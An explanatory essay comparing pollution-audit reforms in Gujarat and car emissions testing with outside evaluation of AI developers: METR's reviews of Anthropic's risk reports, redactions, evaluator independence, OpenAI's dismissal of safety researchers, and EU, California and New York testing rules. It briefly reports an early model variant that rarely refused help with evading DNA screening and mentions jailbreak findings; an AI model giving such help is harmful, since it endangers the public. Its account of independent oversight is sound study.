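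The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards were not working. Factories said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill cost about 40,000. Auditors could hardly have charged so little without skipping some measurements. The board, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the reports were unreliable, and the board reviewed them only superficially.

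### The experiment

The study covered 473 factories in the Gujarat cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For each of 233 factories, the economists picked an auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later and without warning. The colleges were not allowed to audit these factories, so they had no clients to please. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

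The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these factories, without telling the auditors beforehand. These repeat readings, or backchecks, show how far each group's audit readings differed from independent measurements.

| | Factory chose and paid | Random auditor, central pay, backchecks |
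|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | about 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The 29% in the top row is the difference between the share of readings that auditors reported as within the limit under the old system, about 85%, and the share within it in the backchecks, 56%. The error was larger for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, where auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. The 29% may not be exact for all factories, because the economists gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new system.

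If the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because factories spent just enough on filters to comply, the backchecks would have clustered there too, but they did not. The backchecks also found more very clean factories than the auditors had. That is hard to explain if the auditors measured and then adjusted their results in the client's favour, but it makes sense if many of them never measured and just wrote down a number that would attract no attention.

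Some of the gap may have arisen even though auditors reported honestly. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly that day and switch them off afterwards. An honest auditor would then have recorded a low reading, and the surprise backcheck a high one. In the terms used for cars, that would be a test-to-use gap rather than a replication gap. However, cleaning up for visits cannot explain the missing very low readings, and factories under the new system had at least as much reason to do it.

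Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the economists had assigned it than when the factory had hired it. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the factories. The new system had lowered it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the economists' own research centre, reports a 28% fall and applies it to both air and water pollution. The original figures support a fall in water pollution, but the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty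 factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

A tentative calculation put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues warn that the estimate of pollution damage may not fit Gujarat. The total cost includes what factories spent on cutting emissions, but they warn that this figure covers only equipment.

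### What survived when the scheme grew

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, so the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random throughout Gujarat. Factories pay a fixed fee, according to J-PAL, and have no say in who audits them.

The board did not keep the backchecks when the scheme expanded statewide. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment, found that officials were still reading the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. The officials gave no reason, but 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without backchecks, the board cannot easily tell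 whether its auditors are still accurate. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports how accurate the audits are under the statewide scheme, so the 80% drop in false reports describes only the experiment.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but made no changes. Neither had an existing body of third-party auditors or a court order supporting the scheme, and in 2019 their factories still certified themselves once a year.

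In 2025 India's government issued national audit rules that adopt only part of the Gujarat design. The rules bar auditors from projects in which they have a financial, family or past consulting interest, and assign projects at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But factories can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, and the government left fees to later guidelines, as Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports. On 30 December 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change published a list of bidders eligible to run the agency that will certify and supervise the auditors.

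### Garages that compete for drivers

In many places, private garages carry out the regular emissions tests that cars must pass to stay on the road. Drivers choose the garage and can go elsewhere next time. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that California drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

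Neither study had a second test of each car to compare with the first, as the Gujarat experiment had for its factories, so both inferred leniency from pass rates and customers' choices. But pass rates might also be higher in neighbourhoods with many garages because the cars there are better kept. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, detected cheating more directly in Mexico City. A station can pass a dirty car by testing a clean one in its place, and if it uses the same clean car several times in a row, the successive results are too similar. Oliva estimated that at least 9.6% of owners of old cars had paid a bribe, typically of about $20.

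Carmakers have a similar choice when they seek type approval in Europe. National authorities appoint testing organisations, called technical services, to run or witness the tests, and the carmaker chooses one and pays it. An approval from one country is valid throughout the EU, so a carmaker can choose the authority as well. In January 2016, four months after the Volkswagen scandal broke, the European Commission proposed ending these direct payments. The resulting 2018 law tightened supervision of technical services, but carmakers still choose and pay them.

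Leniency is harder to show among technical services than among garages. Independent organisations measured higher road and air resistance than carmakers had declared under the old fuel test, but the rules were so loose that a strict tester might have accepted many of the declared values. Changing who pays the tester can reduce the replication gap, but it would not have exposed Volkswagen's diesels, because they passed the official test.

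### The case for letting the company choose

A carmaker preparing a new model has good reasons to want a particular tester. The tester needs the right equipment and staff who know the technology, must fit into a tight launch schedule, and will see a product that competitors have not. A tester assigned at random may be slower and miss more. Duflo and colleagues partly accept this argument. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial accounting, they suggest assigning the same one for several years. Random assignment was comparatively easy in Gujarat because every audit followed a standard form and covered the same list of pollutants.

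Companies also argue that a tester with a good reputation will report honestly to protect it. *What Does Reputation Buy* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this argument on 17 audit firms that factories hired and paid to audit them. Fifteen reported less pollution than the backchecks found, although the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain for only seven. A few firms were about right on average, and the worst underreported by 1.5 standard deviations.

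Being accurate did not seem to hurt the audit firms. A firm at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 2,800 rupees more per audit than one at the 25th, or 12% of the average fee, though with so few firms this could be chance. Its clients also received 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or the loss of their electricity supply. The economists attribute this to relatively clean factories hiring credible auditors to show the board that they were clean. Honest auditors could therefore win clients through their reputation, but dirty factories could still hire less honest ones, and most readings over the limit went unreported.

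Larger and better-known firms have more reputation to lose, but this evidently did not cancel out the effect of fees on credit rating agencies, most of which are paid by the companies they rate. A study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

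Public testers don't depend on keeping clients, but they have not always done better. For 25 years, Japan's transport ministry accepted data that Mitsubishi had produced with the wrong test method. In a second experiment in Gujarat, recently retired board staff inspected some factories more often, raising the number of inspections from about two a year to four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports in a preliminary analysis that the board cited these factories for more violations, but that pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The estimates are too imprecise to show that better audits worked and extra inspections did not, but they suggest that public inspections don't guarantee lower pollution.

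### Selection, payment, backchecks and penalties

The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, and the economists had too few factories to test each one separately. Its large effect on accuracy is therefore the effect of all the changes together. Evidence for each change on its own is weaker and comes partly from outside the experiment.

New York restricted the price of an emissions test, so garages could not compete freely on price, yet those with more rivals still passed more cars. Controlling the fee is evidently not enough to keep testing strict if customers can switch to a more lenient tester. Assigning auditors to factories at random prevents this, though a factory can still try to bribe its auditor.

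Higher payment alone would probably have done little in Gujarat. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all. An auditor who only wanted money would have taken the higher fee and kept making up the numbers. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The fee does have to cover the cost of an honest test, which the old price did not. Once the fee is fixed and the company cannot choose the tester, whether the company or a central pool pays should matter less, but the experiment did not test this.

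The accuracy bonus may have helped. Pollution readings in the treated factories' audit reports had been falling during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began in 2010, with no such jump in the other group. But the number of firms auditing these factories also rose from 18 to 27 that year, so different auditors may account for part of the jump. The bonus was also too small to make honest auditing more profitable by itself, since an auditor who skipped the measurements saved about 26,000 rupees and lost at most 17,500 in pay. The fear of losing future work probably mattered too.

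That fear depends on **backchecks**, because without them the board could not tell which auditors to strike off for dishonesty. When the colleges began backchecking factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate at other factories under that system. The economists regard this evidence as tentative. Unlike the other measures, backchecks also reveal whether the system is working. The checks that EU law now requires on cars already in use can do the same for technical services.

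Penalties affect factories as well as auditors. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded the pollution limit by up to half, but in more than 70% of cases where it exceeded ten times the limit. Almost all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Factories apparently cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. In March 2025, nearly half of the 11,562 posts on India's state pollution boards were vacant. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chairman of Bihar's board, told Mongabay India that even if auditors report violations, the authorities "will need to do something about it".

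## What happens when outsiders check AI companies' own safety reports?

An auditor in Gujarat could settle a doubtful reading by measuring the chimney gas again. Much of what AI companies publish about safety is harder to check because it consists of written arguments that draw on test scores, staff surveys and expert opinion. Anthropic calls its own arguments risk reports. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, has reviewed several of them, and in 2026 it twice examined Anthropic's claims about automated research.

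Automated research is research and development done by AI models, including building better AI models. It could let models improve faster than people can assess the risks. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a commentary on METR's findings, that an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only about the previous generation.

### A conclusion with too little evidence

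In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about the model's use inside Anthropic. METR thought the survey revealed little about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was problematic. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

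A small survey can establish little, even when every answer is the same. In a hypothetical example, a company asks 20 randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do their job, and all 20 say no. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 14% of the company's researchers could still believe that it could. If one of the 20 never answered and was wrongly counted as a no, that limit rises only to 15%. The miscount therefore matters much less than the size of the sample, though it does make the result look tidier than it was.

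METR also found that Anthropic's argument did not account for the danger models could pose by greatly speeding up research before they automated it completely.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but by May it had results from its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field. METR therefore thought the conclusion was right, even though Anthropic's report gave little reason to believe it. Anyone who knew only that METR agreed would have missed how weak the report's evidence was. That finding is more useful than the agreement, because an equally weak survey could one day support the same conclusion about a dangerous model.

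METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and it published a second version of its review that anticipated the changes. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold this evidence.

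### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy, revised in July, has a threshold for acceleration. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company crosses that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors. METR read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Brinsa reports that METR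 used the private figures to calculate the pace of research implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times the old rate. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe this as about two than as below two.

The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR later said of its own estimate that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If 1.97 is the middle of a range that wide, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is nearly one in two, or somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was on the high side. Readers of the public report had no way to know that the company's estimate was so close to 2.

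METR used Anthropic's own figures, so there was no replication gap. It found the problem by comparing what Anthropic had written privately with what it had published, which nobody without access to the private material could have done.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review and saw only its public findings, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its acceleration threshold by then.

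The definition is open to interpretation. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. If Anthropic was unusually slow in that period, which METR considers possible, doubling that pace would not be enough to meet the threshold. However, the threshold also covers acceleration that the company expects but has not yet seen.

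Anthropic soon changed its position. In the first week of November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. It is unclear whether METR's review, published five days before the amended filing, influenced the change. Some of the change since August probably reflects real progress in those three months, so not all of it counts against the earlier wording.

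### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In November, METR had much more than a report to work from. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

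Brinsa notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It therefore reviewed Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own. If Anthropic had recorded a benchmark score wrongly, METR's estimate would contain the same error.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

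| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the top row understates the total uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include, and METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be low because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

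Access to internal records affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that ability had jumped suddenly once, without a lasting change of pace.

METR also treated informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff as very loose evidence, though they could have produced a much more dramatic estimate. On average, respondents said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and running more experiments may not produce useful results.

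AI's share of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that it was about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that would mean AI added 0.8 times the old pace and other factors added 0.2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

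METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table listing evidence it had seen but could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks and forecasts are very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue.

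Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly convincing, since a company that believes AI is advancing dangerously fast should not publish information that would speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers can't judge how much of the material needed protection without seeing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on both grounds, as Brinsa reports from an Associated Press story.

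METR thought the public now has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Readers can weigh the estimates from the index, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, but they can't retrace how METR got from those to about 2. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

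Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had argued six weeks earlier that evaluators should publish evidence as well as verdicts. Outsiders will always have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but if they can read the evidence, they don't have to trust the evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. They can also tell a rigorous evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. Other developers can learn from published details that competitors seldom share privately. Cotra doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove. "Significantly faster" is a fair example, since almost any measurable speed-up would fit it.

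Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If legislators kept the evidence confidential, a subpoena would let them see it without giving it to competitors.

### Vetoes and redactions

METR had earlier reviewed another part of the August report under more restrictive terms, which let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight.

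The terms that gave Anthropic less control led to far heavier redactions because the evaluators had seen much more confidential information. A report without redactions may only mean that the company showed its reviewers little. The company's redaction rights are a better guide to its control than the amount it redacts. If it is allowed to redact only non-public information, it can hide facts, but if it is allowed to redact any part of the report, it can also delete criticism.

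Another disadvantage of a veto is that outsiders see only the reviews the company allowed. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has ever blocked a review, but if it had blocked an unfavourable one, outsiders could not tell from the published reviews. METR mentions no veto in its statements of the terms for its November reports.

### Is METR independent enough?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company in September to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks for regulators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

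METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre where some of those employees have desks. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that METR would probably fail the test for a financial auditor, who would normally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company.

METR made another such disclosure in November. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Disclosure lets readers allow for a conflict, though it doesn't remove it. The field is small, and expert evaluators are the people AI companies most want to hire, so a strict rule against job discussions could exclude many of the best evaluators.

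Two and a half people working for eleven weeks, a little over half of one person's working year, produced a detailed report on one question. Checking everything a company says about safety would take far more work, which is the objection about staffing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

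The most serious objection is that the company can revoke an evaluator's access. METR took no money from Anthropic, which removes one of the pressures on Gujarat's auditors. But in the Gujarat experiment the factories also lost the power to choose their auditors, while Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and decides what to show them. During the assessment, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A bank can't end its supervisor's visit in that way. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

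Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the case for embedded evaluators. The company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Trusted outsiders can see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of advanced models go wrong, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, among others. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

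METR's record gives some evidence about whether it has been too lenient. Its criticism of the February report is the better evidence of independence, because METR told the public that a published safety argument was inadequate. Its November finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence, because Amodei had already named acceleration as a leading concern in September and McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR agreed both times that the risk was low, so neither review shows what would happen if it considered a model dangerous and the company wanted to release it.

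### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who rely on interviews need a company's staff to speak freely, and a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about whether they can. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

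The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be true, because an employee could break a rule on sensitive information while talking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge whether the rule was reasonable, or whether OpenAI applied it evenly, without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. Whichever account is right, other employees may become more cautious, because they too may be unsure what they are allowed to share. The two organisations could reduce that uncertainty by agreeing in advance on a written rule for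 what staff may tell an evaluator.

In the car cases, a whistleblower exposed Daihatsu's altered crash-test cars, and a Volkswagen employee departed from the approved script and told California's regulators about the diesels. Neither disclosure would have been likely if outsiders had received only approved messages.

### What companies do with the findings

Even a frank public review is of limited use if the company ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had acted on outsiders' findings. It covered evaluations that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

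| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

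Of the findings in the second-to-last row, 86% had no response that met the study's standard, and the other 25 did. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company described publicly and explicitly attributed to the finding.

Companies may still have acted on the other 154. A company may fix a flaw without announcing it, perhaps because an announcement would tell attackers where to look. It may announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who prompted it, or replace the model with one that no longer has the flaw. For example, SecureBio recently tested GPT-6.2 Astra, too late for the study to include, and told OpenAI that an early variant rarely refused to help with evading DNA screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request. If only SecureBio had described that change,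 the study's method would have recorded no response from the company.

Deciding whether a response meets the requirement to be proportionate also takes judgement, and a company that made a small change might disagree with the researchers about whether it was enough. Several findings may concern the same weakness. If ten reports describe similar jailbreaks and the company never publicly credits any of them, they could add ten to the count, even if one new safeguard stopped them all.

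Companies may therefore have responded adequately to anywhere from 14% to 100% of the significant findings. The share is 14% if they took no unreported action, 57% if they quietly fixed half of the remaining 154, and 100% if they quietly fixed them all. Public records can't narrow this range, because the study counted only the responses that companies disclosed. The Belfer Center concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

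The study found slightly more evidence of a response from governments. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action.

If a developer repairs a flaw without announcing it, customers can't tell whether a published flaw affects the model they are using. The original tester also can't easily check the repair without knowing that it exists and which version contains it. California's regulators could check Volkswagen's supposed repair because the company had announced the recall.

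## What do laws and agreements require AI developers to have checked?

METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, and SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra only because OpenAI supplied the model. The European Union has come closest to passing a law that would make such checks compulsory. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their own risk assessments. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government gets early access to some models under terms it has not released.

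| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | US federal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer publish results? | A summary, with exceptions | A summary | Information on its safety protocols | No known duty |
| Must an outsider test the model? | Yes, if the developer signed the Code, with two exceptions | No | No | Voluntary on paper |
| Who chooses the outsider? | The developer, or the Commission for its own tests | The developer, if it uses one | The developer, if it uses one | The government |
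| Is there testing after release? | Yes | Not required | Not required | Not disclosed |
| What is the penalty for a false statement? | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for misleading the Commission | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Not disclosed |

### The European duty and its exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, but it doesn't specify whether the company or an outsider must do this. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies sign to show that they comply with the Act, requires them to bring in an outsider. According to the European Commission, this part of the Code is relevant only to the few developers whose models could pose "systemic risk", such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most of these developers have signed the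 Code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, so it has to satisfy the Act in some other way.

Before release, a developer that has signed the Code must have qualified outsiders test the model for each such risk. The developer must give them enough computing, information and time, and where appropriate a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of suitable time for most tests. SecureBio delivered its final report on Astra 18 calendar days after it received the model. This is not necessarily a breach, because the four weeks are an example and SecureBio's work may not have been the test OpenAI relies on under the Code.

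A developer may go without an outside test if it searches early for a qualified tester, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A developer may also skip the outside test if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must create no materially different danger, have no known feature that materially increases the risk, and score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not matter for the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on sale before the Code appeared in July 2025. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company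 shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

This exemption is sensible for small models, and a new flagship can rarely use it because it usually scores higher than earlier models. But the developer itself runs the benchmarks that decide whether an outsider tests the model. Suppose the reference model scores 60, and the new model would score 66 with good tools but gets 59 in a hurried run. The new model then meets the condition on scores, and no outsider runs the test that would have revealed the missing seven points. The Code does require thorough elicitation and a wide safety margin, and the developer must justify the exemption to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

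When an outsider tests the model, the developer chooses the tester. Under the Code, the tester should have expertise in the risk, good information security and a commitment to protect confidential information, and the developer must explain its choice to the AI Office. These requirements offer some protection, but factories in Gujarat also chose their auditors from a list of qualified firms, and many of those auditors reported false readings.

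The rules for testing after release are more favorable to outsiders. A developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market, to the model's written reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Vals AI got almost nothing but refusals when it asked Claude Fable 5 about biology, and could have measured the model's knowledge with such access. The developer may not retaliate legally against evaluators who follow the rules, or delay publication by more than 30 business days unless publication would itself be dangerous or there is a similarly strong reason. But the developer sets the criteria for applicants, and models that count as similarly safe are also exempt from these rules.

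### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

The AI Office receives the developer's full report on the model, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial details, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

For each relevant test, the full report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and answers. Five examples can show the kind of test, but they are a poor check on the grading. If the grader got 5% of the answers wrong, five random examples would include no wrongly graded answers 77% of the time (0.95⁵). An inspector would need 59 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Code lets the AI Office ask for a larger sample.

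### When the Commission tests a model itself

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself to investigate a systemic risk, or if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance. This power took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks earlier, sets the rules for using it.

The Commission can demand the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and every level of access that the company's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the testers' work, which helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training.

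The Commission also picks the experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert. Developers can object to an expert but, like the tested companies in the Gujarat experiment, cannot choose one. Unlike in that experiment, the Commission does not assign testers at random.

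It is unclear how often the Commission will use these powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves model access, fines and recalls for cases where talks are not enough. The Commission does not have to test a fixed share of models, whereas America's EPA repeats 15 to 20% of carmakers' certification tests. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

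Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. This provision covers what a company tells the Commission, not what it says in a public system card. California's law deals more directly with flattering claims in system cards.

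### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and control catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so.

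An earlier version of the law, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, a weaker check than repeating their tests. The final law does not require audits. A later analysis for the Assembly lists other concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

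A large developer can also incur that penalty by breaking its own framework. If the framework promises an outside retest, the developer has to arrange one. A promise only to "consider" a retest is hard to break, so the law makes firm promises riskier than vague ones. A developer can withdraw a promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

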